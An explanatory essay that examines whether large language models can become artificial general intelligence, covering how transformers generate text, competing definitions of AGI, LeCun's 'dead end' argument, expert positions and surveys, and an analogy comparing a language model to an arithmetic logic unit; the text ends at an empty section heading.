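# Can a large language model become a general intelligence? The dispute, and the comparison with an arithmetic logic unit

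## What a language model is, and what "general intelligence" means

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that language models are a dead end on the way to AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He said progress needs systems with persistent memory, an ability to plan and a grasp of the physical world. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), replies that even if AGI does need a new design, it could arrive within a few years. Another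 rebuttal compares the model with an arithmetic logic unit (ALU), the part of a processor that does the calculating. An ALU is not a computer by itself either, but that is no reason to build computers without one. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "language model" and "general intelligence", and they use both terms loosely.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything. Developers can also turn images, audio and video into tokens, so a "language" model may take in more than text.

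Take the prompt "The opposite of unhappiness is". The tokenizer converts it into a short list of numbers, and the network replaces each number with a vector, a longer list of numbers that encodes something like the token's possible meanings. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design that underlies modern large language models, attention layers mix information from earlier tokens into the vector of each later one. The vector for "bat", in Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. At the end of the stack a final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

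$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A forward pass is one run of the model, from input tokens to next-token probabilities. It does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

A forward pass outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one token. If the vocabulary held only "h", "joy" and "the", with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature $T$ of 1 would be 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. A rule that always takes the most likely token would pick "h", while a rule that samples would pick "joy" about one time in four. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "joy" would fall to about 12 percent, with the same weights and the same prompt. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses this point to argue against the claim that language models can only produce the average of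 the internet. Low temperatures and standing instructions from the product's developer account for much of the familiar cautious "assistant voice".

Suppose the rule picks "h". Ordinary software appends it to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer sequence, and a good model now gives "appiness" nearly all of the probability. The software appends that too, and repeats the process until the rule picks a token that marks the end of the answer. This is called autoregressive generation. The second pass receives only the token "h" from the first, apart from intermediate results that save time but that the network could recompute from the text.

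The input also has a maximum length. The context window is the limited stretch of tokens that the model can take into account in one forward pass. *L2MAC* (2023), a paper on generating long computer programs, represents a language model as a function $l: \Sigma^c \to \mathcal{P}(\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the set of tokens, $c$ is the length of the context and $\mathcal{P}(\Sigma)$ is the set of probability distributions over tokens. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on the output unless it is put back.

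The weights come from pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. For example, $-\log p$ is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 3.0 when $p$ is 0.05. Lin stresses that the result is an approximation to how text continues given its context, not a table of stored replies. Developers then freeze the weights, so the base model does not keep learning while people use it.

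### Four things that people call "an LLM"

In its narrowest use, "language model" refers to the network in one forward pass. The network uses a fixed stack of layers to map a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next token, so a single pass cannot write a sentence.

When the same network runs in a loop, it can write at length, and it can work on a problem in stages because whatever it has written becomes part of its input. The intermediate text a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. A claim about how much computation fits into one forward pass may therefore be false of the same network when it generates a thousand tokens.

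Most people only use models that have been through post-training, the further training that follows pretraining on next-token prediction. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They also collect human judgements of its outputs and train it to produce the kind people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success, to reward right answers and actions. The model still returns next-token probabilities, but post-training has shaped them as well as text from the internet. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the picture of it as a filter laid over a neutral core.

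Customers buy a product that wraps the post-trained model in a scaffold, ordinary software that stores data, calls tools and controls when the model is called again. Benchmark organisers often call this a "harness". Even a plain chatbot has one. According to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, the scaffold gives the model the entire conversation again on every turn, along with instructions the user may never see. In more elaborate products, the scaffold treats some outputs as commands. If the model produces a database query, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context for the next pass. This lets the product steer a long series of actions, though each call to the model is still a next-token prediction.

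It is easy to confuse these things when discussing memory. Lin distinguishes between information held in the weights, in the context and in an external store. Suppose a user tells a chatbot her name. The weights don't change. Her name stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, and if the product saves it to a database, the scaffold can insert it into the context of another conversation a month later. The claim "LLMs can't remember what you told them last month" would then be false of the product, though still true of the frozen network.

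Published policies contain the same mistake. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that some models were trained only on material from before a certain date and so give an incomplete picture. Lin objects that this is true only of systems that rely on their weights alone, and that many deployed systems retrieve current documents. Similarly, in the argument over AGI, one side lists what the network lacks and the other points to what a product can do. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) turns the division between model and system into a design principle, in which the model should act as a processor that need not remember, and the layers above it should handle long-term memory and multi-step planning. On that view, LeCun's demand for persistent memory and planning would apply to the whole system. A comparison with hardware cannot by itself establish whether those layers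 can supply what he has in mind.

### What would count as general intelligence

Suppose a system can pass any written exam in law, medicine, accounting or any other field. A firm puts it to work for a week, and colleagues explain the firm's habits and correct the system's mistakes, but the following Monday it knows no more about the job than when it started. Is it generally intelligent?

Whether a large language model can become a general intelligence depends on the definition, and under at least one well-known definition the answer is close to no. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors (what it started with), its experience (how much it practised) and how hard it is to generalise from that practice to the tasks. If two systems have the same priors and the same practice,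 the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data or built-in knowledge. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to use some general ability to learn it, but we can't make the same inference about a chess program.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, describes a similar practice in his undated letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. When a laboratory wants a model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance, its researchers may have to find or generate data for it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng observes that people generalise to a far wider range of tasks from much less text. He still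 considers language models more general than earlier AI, which could typically do only one job.

The imagined employee gained no skill from a week of experience, so its efficiency on the tasks of this job is nil, whatever its examination results. Chollet's formal framework distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates. A skill program maps situations to responses and may have some working memory. The intelligent system also has a self-update function, which changes the system's state in response to feedback. One of his examples of an intelligent system is a procedure that generates and trains neural networks to play games; the finished network for one game is the skill program. By analogy, a language model with frozen weights looks more like the skill program, and the laboratory's training process more like the intelligent system. The analogy is imperfect, because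 a skill program can adapt to new situations within its task, and a language model's "task" may be wide enough to include much of what we would ordinarily call learning.

Most other definitions are based on what a system can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several. One is from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Another is from OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By Hassabis's standard the employee should fail, because picking up a new job is a cognitive task that people do all the time. A test made up only of written exams would not reveal that failure.

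Under OpenAI's definition, whether a language model can be a general intelligence depends on what kinds of work the economy pays for. Some work, such as translating a contract, resembles an exam, while other work, such as managing a client who has changed her mind, does not. If exam-like work made up most of what the economy pays for, a system that never learned on the job could qualify, but testing the model alone would not tell us whether it did.

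A third approach borrows from the testing of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. Ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each count for 10 percent of the total score. One of them is long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep new information from recent experience. The definition deliberately leaves out economic value, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

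Give the employee full marks for everything else, including the seeing and hearing that no written paper tests. It scores 90 percent, and AGI requires 100. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee this very case, compare it to amnesia and recommend that evaluators report the profile along with the total. How much a single gap should cost is a choice about arithmetic. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that general intelligence means adequacy in every domain, and compares models under a range of exponents $p$ for combining the scores. In a power mean,

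$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and smaller values give more weight to low scores. An employee with nine abilities at 100 and one at 0 scores 90 when $p = 1$, 81 when $p = 0.5$, and close to 0 as $p$ approaches 0, so how near the employee comes to general intelligence depends on the choice of $p$.

The definitions also give different results for real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It did not hold under Chollet's definition or the psychometric one, and it was undecided under the economic one for lack of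 evidence that the systems replace labour. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is an illustration rather than a measurement, and newer systems might change some of the results.

LeCun's more basic objection is that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. He said at the Delhi summit that humans are "extremely specialised" and seem general to themselves because they can only imagine problems that they can understand. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, give the example of Magnus Carlsen. He is widely considered the best human chess player ever, but a modern program beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by the standards of humans, who are bad at it.

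Hassabis and Elon Musk have answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right as far as it goes, and a standard that assumes unlimited memory is an odd one for telling minds apart. Chollet had already conceded in 2019 that human intelligence is narrow in this sense. For example, people find near-optimal short routes through a small set of cities, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when the task is to find the longest route. But he drew the opposite lesson, that researchers should keep the human range as their standard because it is the only one they can meaningfully assess.

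This complaint is a stronger objection to the word "general" than to the dispute itself. Without the word, one can still ask whether a language model could come to do, or learn to do, the range of things that people do. LeCun's own case against language models is about human-level ability in everything, including areas beyond language, coding and mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. The imagined employee fails by that measure as badly as it does by Chollet's definition.

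A scaffold could give the employee a notebook by saving notes on the day's corrections each evening and putting the relevant ones back into the context window each morning. By Friday the product would fill in the firm's forms correctly, though no weight in the network had changed. In Chollet's formalism, the state that gets updated is a string of bits, which could be stored in a file as well as in the weights, so the week now seems to count as learning if the skill really improved. Hendrycks and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They class the use of long contexts and outside retrieval to make up for missing memory as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the deficit and break down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The disagreement may not matter to the firm while the forms are correct, at least until the notes no longer fit in the context window.

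## The argument that a language model cannot be generally intelligent by itself

The employee with the notebook is a whole product, but the best-known argument against language models is about the network inside it. People seldom write the argument out in full. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A trained language model is a fixed function from text to next-token probabilities.
2. General intelligence needs some further feature, such as lasting memory, learning from experience or predicting the effects of actions.
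3. No such fixed function has that feature.
4. So a language model alone is not a general intelligence.
5. So language models do not lead to a general intelligence.

Step 4 is the sufficiency claim, that a language model alone is not enough. Step 5 is the dead-end claim, that building on language models will not lead to general intelligence. Critics often make both claims together, and a listener persuaded of step 4 may believe step 5 too. But someone can accept the first four steps and still expect AGI by 2029 from language models with better memory. Demis Hassabis's recent statements come close to this view.

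### How well the first four steps hold up

Step 1 is true of the network as most people use it, but the function is fixed only because developers choose to stop training the network. If they continued training it after release, the function would keep changing. Step 1 also applies only to a single forward pass, not to a long run of them.

Support for step 2 depends on how general intelligence is defined. Chollet's definition makes learning from experience part of intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues include memory storage among their ten abilities, so step 2 is nearly true by definition under either. Anyone who defends step 2 using OpenAI's definition has to show that most paid work requires memory or on-the-job learning.

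Critics also disagree about which feature is missing, and this makes a large difference to step 3. Suppose the missing feature is learning from experience. Write the model as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and let $q$ be a clerk's question about which billing code goes on a client's invoices. On Monday the model gets the code wrong and the clerk corrects it. On Friday she asks again in a new conversation. Nobody has changed the weights, so

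$$f_\theta(q)\ \text{on Friday} \;=\; f_\theta(q)\ \text{on Monday},$$

and the model is exactly as likely to get the code wrong as it was before. Here step 3 is nearly a matter of definition. If a scaffold has saved the correction as a note $n$ and puts it in front of the question, the network computes $f_\theta(n, q)$ instead, which may be a very different set of probabilities. The function itself hasn't changed, however, and step 4 is only about the function.

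If the missing feature is the ability to predict the effects of actions, a fixed function can have it. For example, ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown at speed $v$ and angle $\alpha$ over level ground travels a distance of $v^2 \sin(2\alpha)/g$. This formula never changes, and it correctly predicts that throwing the ball twice as fast will send it four times as far. The world models that LeCun wants to build would also be fixed functions if their developers froze them after training. So if language models can't predict consequences, the reason can't be that they are fixed functions. It has to be what these models have or haven't learned, which is an empirical question.

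In an interview from the first half of 2026, which the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported, LeCun offers as evidence the example of a user who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many language models recommend walking because it is so close, although the car has to get there too. He argues that a model can describe what might happen after an action, but only by reproducing patterns of language from its training data. A person waiting to cross a road runs a quick simulation of the traffic, and LeCun thinks a language model has no such simulation.

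He makes a similar complaint about planning. He says that a model writing a chain of thought compares passages by how much they sound like a good plan, rather than comparing the states of the world that the plans would bring about.

The car wash example illustrates LeCun's claim well but is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A later model might answer the question correctly, and LeCun could fairly reply that it had only seen more text about car washes. His claim is about what happens inside the network, so testing it would require examining the network's internals or giving the model situations unlike anything in its training data. Whether training on next-token prediction can produce an internal simulation is a separate question.

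Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a different diagnosis in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (March 2025). He said that current approaches "all involve training large feedforward circuits", in which information flows one way from input to output. He argued that such circuits represent concepts poorly because they have to be enormous to represent a concept even approximately, need vast amounts of data, and still leave gaps. His example was that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

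Russell's point could be put into step 2 by making compact, gap-free concepts the missing feature. The argument would then have little to do with memory, and it would apply to much more than language models, since the Go programs aren't language models. His description also fits one forward pass better than autoregressive generation, where the output becomes part of the next input. He may still be right about the gaps. But he and LeCun could both be right about step 4 for unrelated reasons, and fixing the problem LeCun describes might not fix the one Russell describes.

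### The extra premise behind the dead-end claim

Step 5 follows from step 4 only if we also assume that nobody can add the missing feature while keeping the language model at the core of the system. "Core" is vague, but it suggests that the model does most of the reasoning and chooses what the system does next. People who compare the model with an ALU try to accept step 4 while rejecting this assumption.

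Step 5 is false if an engineer can add the feature in any of three ways, even if every earlier step is true. She might try to add it in the scaffold, by giving the model notes, search tools or a simulator it can call. She might try to add it in the weights, by continuing to train the model after release. Or she might change the original training so that the model learns from images, video or the outcomes of its own actions as well as from text.

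LeCun states the premise explicitly. According to 鉅亨網, he regards retrieval, tool calls and loops in which a model reviews its own work as external additions that do not change the model's basic way of learning and understanding the world. This is true of retrieval, which alters no weights, but it supports step 5 only if the missing feature has to be inside the network. A file seems good enough for remembering a client's billing code. LeCun's premise is much more plausible when the task is to predict the result of an action that nobody has tried before, since a file of past results may be little help.

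LeCun also addresses changes to the training. He says that vision-language-action models, which extend language models to the control of robots, have by now basically failed. Each new task needs its own large set of demonstrations, which is expensive, and the resulting skills are brittle. The same report cites VLATest, a 2025 study that tested seven of these models and found that success rates dropped sharply when the lighting or the camera angle changed. That is decent evidence against those seven designs, but the premise is that no design of this kind can work, and seven failures are far too few to establish it. Robots may also be the hardest case, so a system that can't fold laundry might still learn to run an accounts department.

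People sometimes mistake a narrower claim for the dead-end claim. In Delhi in February 2026, LeCun said that nobody can reach human-level intelligence by "training only on text", as Hindustan Times reported. This could be true without applying to models that also train on images and sound, as many now do. But LeCun went further in the same speech, saying that "generative approaches should be abandoned for real-world understanding" because they work for language, which comes in discrete pieces, and fail on continuous and noisy data. That would rule out a model that predicts video the way today's models predict text.

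Even so, LeCun uses language models himself, and the system he describes in the 鉅亨網 interview includes one as one of its three layers. The language model would handle conversation, recall knowledge, and do some tasks directly in areas such as code and mathematics, where he thinks language is enough for reasoning. A world model would predict consequences and plan, and a third layer would hold the system's goals and safety constraints. His claim that language models are a dead end therefore amounts to saying that a language model can't be the part that controls the system.

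This makes the claim much less dramatic than the headlines. In a future product, a language model might talk to the user and write the code while a different kind of network does the planning. Two engineers could agree about every detail of how it works and still disagree about whether language models had "led to" it. Language models might also lead to AGI without being part of it, if researchers use them to help design whatever replaces them. A premise about what can be at the core of AGI does not rule that out.

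### Who holds which claim

The table gives the positions of some prominent participants, with the date of the statement that best shows each one.

| Who | When | Is a language model alone enough? | Can it stay at the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | July 2026 | No | No |
| Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning | September 2025 | No | No |
| Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher | June 2025 | No | He expects not |
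| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | September 2025 | No | Perhaps as one part of a hybrid |
| François Chollet | December 2024 | No | Less clearly "no" than before |
| Andrew Ng | Undated | Not within a few years | He does not deny it |
| Demis Hassabis | December 2025 to October 2026 | Possibly, but he lists several gaps | Yes |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, AI researchers | October 2023 | Yes, in the most important respects | Yes |

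Throughout 2026, LeCun has said that language models will fall short, but the goal he judges them against has varied. In January he told the Financial Times that they are a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). In Delhi in February he said the same about human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in Paris in July he called language models useful but argued that they will not get us to real intelligence. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than human-level intelligence, so someone could accept the January statement and reject the February one.

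LeCun also told 鉅亨網 in an interview that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone, although he added that a solution may not exist by then. He has a commercial interest in being right because of his company, AMI, whose first funding round was a reported $1 billion, according to Dina. Hassabis, who runs the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, has the opposite interest.

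Sutton gives perhaps the purest version of the extra premise. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world by which to judge its success. He disagreed with Patel's suggestion that such a model could at least be a good starting point for a system that then learns from experience. If Sutton is right, a language model is the wrong starting point even with memory or tools added.

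Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. In his essays *Foom & Doom* (June 2025), he expects language models to level off and a different learning algorithm, more like the brain's, to produce AGI. This forecast could come true even if the extra premise is false and a language model could eventually have become AGI.

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, and he repeated the argument in a New York Times essay in September 2025. He is scathing about the idea that scaling alone will produce AGI. But the kind of hybrid he favours could still include a language model, so his argument supports the claim that a language model is not enough by itself more directly than the claim that language models are a dead end.

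Chollet has partly changed his position. In June 2024 he told Patel that the industry's focus on language models had set back progress towards AGI by years. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to write long chains of thought before answering, did very well on puzzles that Chollet had designed to resist memorisation. He wrote that o3, unlike earlier GPT models, could adapt to tasks it had not encountered before, but that it was still not AGI. In terms of the five steps, he had accepted that a system built around a language model could have some of the feature he thought was missing, though he had not changed his definition of intelligence.

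Ng's *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* rejects two opposite kinds of hype, that language models are a path to AGI "in just a few years" and that they are good only for demonstrations. Ng suggests that people may generalise better because they learn continuously from feedback, or because they have better ways of representing what isn't text. He calls the way language models turn images into tokens "a hack". These points support step 4. But he also thinks future breakthroughs might let developers improve language models less laboriously, and he expects rapid progress even without them. He doesn't claim that language models will never lead to AGI, so he doesn't assert step 5, although critics of the industry sometimes count him as an ally.

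Hassabis leaves open whether step 4 is true and firmly rejects step 5, although he is usually cited as thinking that language models are necessary but not sufficient. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that, in an April 2026 interview with Y Combinator, he listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems and said that systems also need to become more consistent. Those remarks seem to match steps 2 to 4. But in December 2025 he had said that scaled-up versions of current systems would at the very least be a key component of AGI and might turn out to be the whole of it.

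Hassabis's estimates of when AGI will arrive have also shortened quickly. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, which means 2030 at the earliest. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner. In October he gave two to three years in a profile carried by Mint, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which puts his estimate from earlier in the year at three to five. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) warns that other outlets quote longer estimates from February, so it is uncertain exactly how his estimate changed, but it did get shorter. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which is probably a reason to discount his forecasts a little.

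The shorter dates do not come from a lower standard. Hassabis has proposed a severe test for AGI, which a system could not pass by recall alone. The system would be trained only on what people knew up to 1911, and would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would reject step 2 of the argument. In a 2023 essay in Noema, they claimed that the leading language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They pointed to the range of topics, tasks and languages that a single model could handle, and to its ability to follow new instructions. On that view, lasting memory might improve a general intelligence but is not required for one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the question of definition by forecasting what systems will do. In remarks from January 2025 that The Free Press Journal cites, he expected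 AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task by about 2027 or 2028. That forecast could come true whether a system's memory was in its weights or in a database.

The dead-end claim is partly independent of forecasts about when AGI will arrive. Scott Alexander's reply to LeCun is that a new paradigm might arrive within a few years, and someone who agreed with both of them would accept the dead-end claim and still expect AGI soon. Ng's slow and laborious path could in principle end at a general system with a language model at its core. We therefore can't infer an expert's view of step 5 from whether they expect AGI in 2029 or 2060.

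### Surveys of researchers

The figure critics cite most often is that 76 percent of respondents to a survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey of 475 people accompanied the work of a panel from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Francesca Rossi, then the association's president, chaired the panel of 24 experienced researchers, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 percent of the respondents were academics and 53 percent were from North America.

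Live Science reported this as a verdict on scaling up large language models and wrote in its headline that scientists agree current models are a "dead end". But the question was about "current AI approaches", which include more than language models, and about "scaling up" those approaches, which is much narrower than building on them. A researcher who expects AGI to come from a language model plus a new kind of memory should answer "unlikely", because scaling wouldn't add the new memory. LeCun should also answer "unlikely". The 76 percent therefore supports something close to the sufficiency claim, but we can't infer from it how many of those researchers accept the dead-end claim.

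The 475 respondents may not all have answered the question, either. They could choose which themes to answer, and AAAI (2025) reports that only 31 percent answered the questions on embodied AI, the study of agents that act in the physical world, and warns about self-selection there. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent would be about 112 people out of 147, rather than 361 out of 475. Researchers with strong opinions about AGI may also have been the most likely to answer.

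The panel's text explains the argument better than the percentage does. The Decoder lists the shortcomings that the researchers identified in current systems, including weak long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past episodes. Critics cite these shortcomings in step 2. The chapter on embodied AI goes further and argues that an agent that only observes text or video cannot learn how to act for itself, because text leaves out the everyday knowledge that its readers already share.

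Yet the same AAAI chapter does not assert the extra premise. It mentions good work on adapting language models to write plans for robots, and it lists as an open question whether existing language and vision models can improve embodied systems. It also says that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for an agent with broad human-level abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a headline about a dead end.

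The survey is also getting old. Live Science reported in March 2025 that some respondents pointed to flat benchmark scores and to the fact that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not yet appeared. OpenAI released it that August. A respondent in early 2025 may not have counted reinforcement learning on long chains of thought as a "current approach", but it is now standard. The phrase would mean something different to a researcher today, so repeating the question would not clearly show whether opinion had changed.

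A more useful survey would ask separately about three cases: a larger language model with nothing added, a language model with new forms of memory and learning built into or around it, and a system in which the language model handles only language and something else does the planning. LeCun would reject the first two and accept the third. Hassabis would probably consider the second the most likely. The AAAI question groups both men's doubts about the first case in the same 76 percent.

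## The comparison with an arithmetic logic unit

Someone who doubts that a larger language model will be enough for general intelligence, but thinks one with new forms of memory and learning might be, is treating the model as one part of a machine. A short way to defend this view is to compare the model to an ALU, the circuit that does a computer's arithmetic but cannot do most of what we expect of a computer.

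### What an ALU does and what it leaves to other circuits

An ALU takes two operands, which are the numbers to work on, and an operation code, a pattern of bits that selects what to do with them. If the operands are 5 and 3 and the code is the one for addition, 8 appears at the output after a short delay. Most ALUs also output a few status signals, for example to indicate that the result was zero or that an addition produced a carry. We can write this as

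$$(y, s) = g(a, b, o),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the operands, $o$ is the operation code, $y$ is the result and $s$ stands for the status signals. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to earlier results. When the next pair of numbers arrives at the inputs, the 8 is gone unless some other circuit has stored it.

Texas Instruments introduced the first complete ALU on a single chip, the 74181, in February 1970. It had the equivalent of about 75 logic gates and worked on four-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15. Its control inputs selected one of 32 operations, 16 arithmetic and 16 logical, and the standard version produced a result in 22 nanoseconds. It could add and subtract but had no operation for multiplying or dividing. A 74181 could not run a program on its own, but Digital Equipment Corporation used it in several of its PDP-11 minicomputers, and Xerox used it in the Alto, the first computer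 with a graphical desktop.

Those machines needed other circuits to do what the ALU couldn't. A register stores one number until the machine overwrites it. One register, the program counter, holds the position of the next instruction. The control unit fetches the instruction at that position and decodes it to determine which registers to connect to the ALU, which operation code to send and where to put the result. It then advances the program counter by one, or sets it to another position if the instruction is a jump. An ALU, registers and a control unit together make up a central processing unit (CPU). In the von Neumann architecture, the standard design for computers since the 1940s, the CPU works with a memory that stores both the instructions and the data.

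A computer can also handle bigger numbers than its ALU can. The Nova 1200, a 1970 minicomputer, worked on 16-bit numbers, which go up to 65,535, but it had only one 74181. It ran each number through the chip four bits at a time, and the rest of the machine kept the pieces and the carries in order.

### Multiplying with a circuit that can't multiply

Two 74181 chips side by side make an eight-bit ALU, which can handle numbers up to 255. Suppose we want it to calculate 13 × 11. In binary 11 is 1011, which means 8 + 2 + 1, so the answer is 13 × 8 plus 13 × 2 plus 13 × 1. Each of those terms is 13 doubled some number of times, and the ALU can double a number by adding it to itself.

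We give the ALU four registers. One holds a running total, which starts at 0. Another holds the operand 13, ready for doubling, and a third holds the multiplier 11. The last holds a "mask", starting at 1, which picks out one binary digit of the multiplier at a time. It works through the logical operation AND, which returns a 1 only in the places where both numbers have a 1. For example, 11 AND 2 is 2, because 11 contains a 2 when written as 8 + 2 + 1, while 11 AND 4 is 0. The memory holds this program:

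1. AND the multiplier with the mask.
2. If the result was zero, jump to instruction 4.
3. Add the doubled operand to the running total.
4. Add the doubled operand to itself.
5. Add the mask to itself.
6. AND the mask with 16.
7. If the result was zero, jump back to instruction 1. Otherwise stop.

The machine runs this loop four times. The table shows the operand and mask at the start of each pass and the total at the end.

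| Round | Doubled operand | Mask | 11 AND mask | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 26 | 2 | 2 | 39 |
| 3 | 52 | 4 | 0 | 39 |
| 4 | 104 | 8 | 8 | 143 |

The ALU carried out 19 operations, 11 additions and 8 ANDs, and never received 13 and 11 together as inputs. The registers kept the 39 while the ALU doubled 26 and 52. Without them, the ALU could still add 13 and 26, but the machine would have nowhere to keep the result. In the third round the AND gave zero, so the control unit set the program counter to 4 instead of 3 and the machine skipped the addition. The method of multiplying was in the program, which a person had to write.

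The scaffold that saved the clerk's correction about a billing code did much the same job as the register with the running total.

### The rebuttal as an argument

The comparison circulates as a reply to critics of language models, and it has no known author. Written out, it goes like this:

1. An ALU by itself can't run a program.
2. Computers built around ALUs run programs.
3. So a part can lack an ability that a system built on it has.
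4. So even if a language model alone is not a general intelligence, it doesn't follow that no system built on one will be.

The comparison is an argument by counterexample. The critic's bare inference, from the sufficiency claim to the dead-end claim, has the form "part $c$ lacks property $P$, so any system $S$ built on $c$ lacks $P$". An ALU can't run programs by itself, but a computer built on one can, so the premise is true and the conclusion is false. This one case shows that the form is invalid, however much or little a language model resembles an ALU in other ways. Logicians would call the mistake a fallacy of composition.

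But an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, and some limits of a part do carry over to the whole. A chain, for example, can't hold more than its weakest link can. A critic who explains why a general intelligence would be more like the chain than the computer is no longer just inferring the limits of the whole from those of a part. LeCun's explanation is that retrieval, tools and loops leave the model's basic way of understanding the world unchanged, and the example of the ALU gives no reason to think he is wrong.

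Anyone who makes this rebuttal also gives up the sufficiency claim, because comparing a language model with an ALU means accepting that the model is only part of the machine. Hassabis has not conceded this much. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the sufficiency claim and wouldn't need the comparison.

Scott Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten also grants the critics their premise, but it is about timing. He starts from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. One way to make this precise is to say that if the last breakthrough was $a$ years ago, the chance of still waiting after another $t$ years is

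$$\frac{a}{a+t}.$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance reaches 50 percent after nine more years and 25 percent after three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. For an advance of that size, the same formula gives a 50 percent chance after 16 years and 25 percent after a little over five, which matches his figures. The estimate rests on very few past cases and ignores how hard the next advance might be. Still, it would apply even if the eventual design did not include language models, whereas the ALU comparison is meant to describe a design that does.

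### The same point without the hardware

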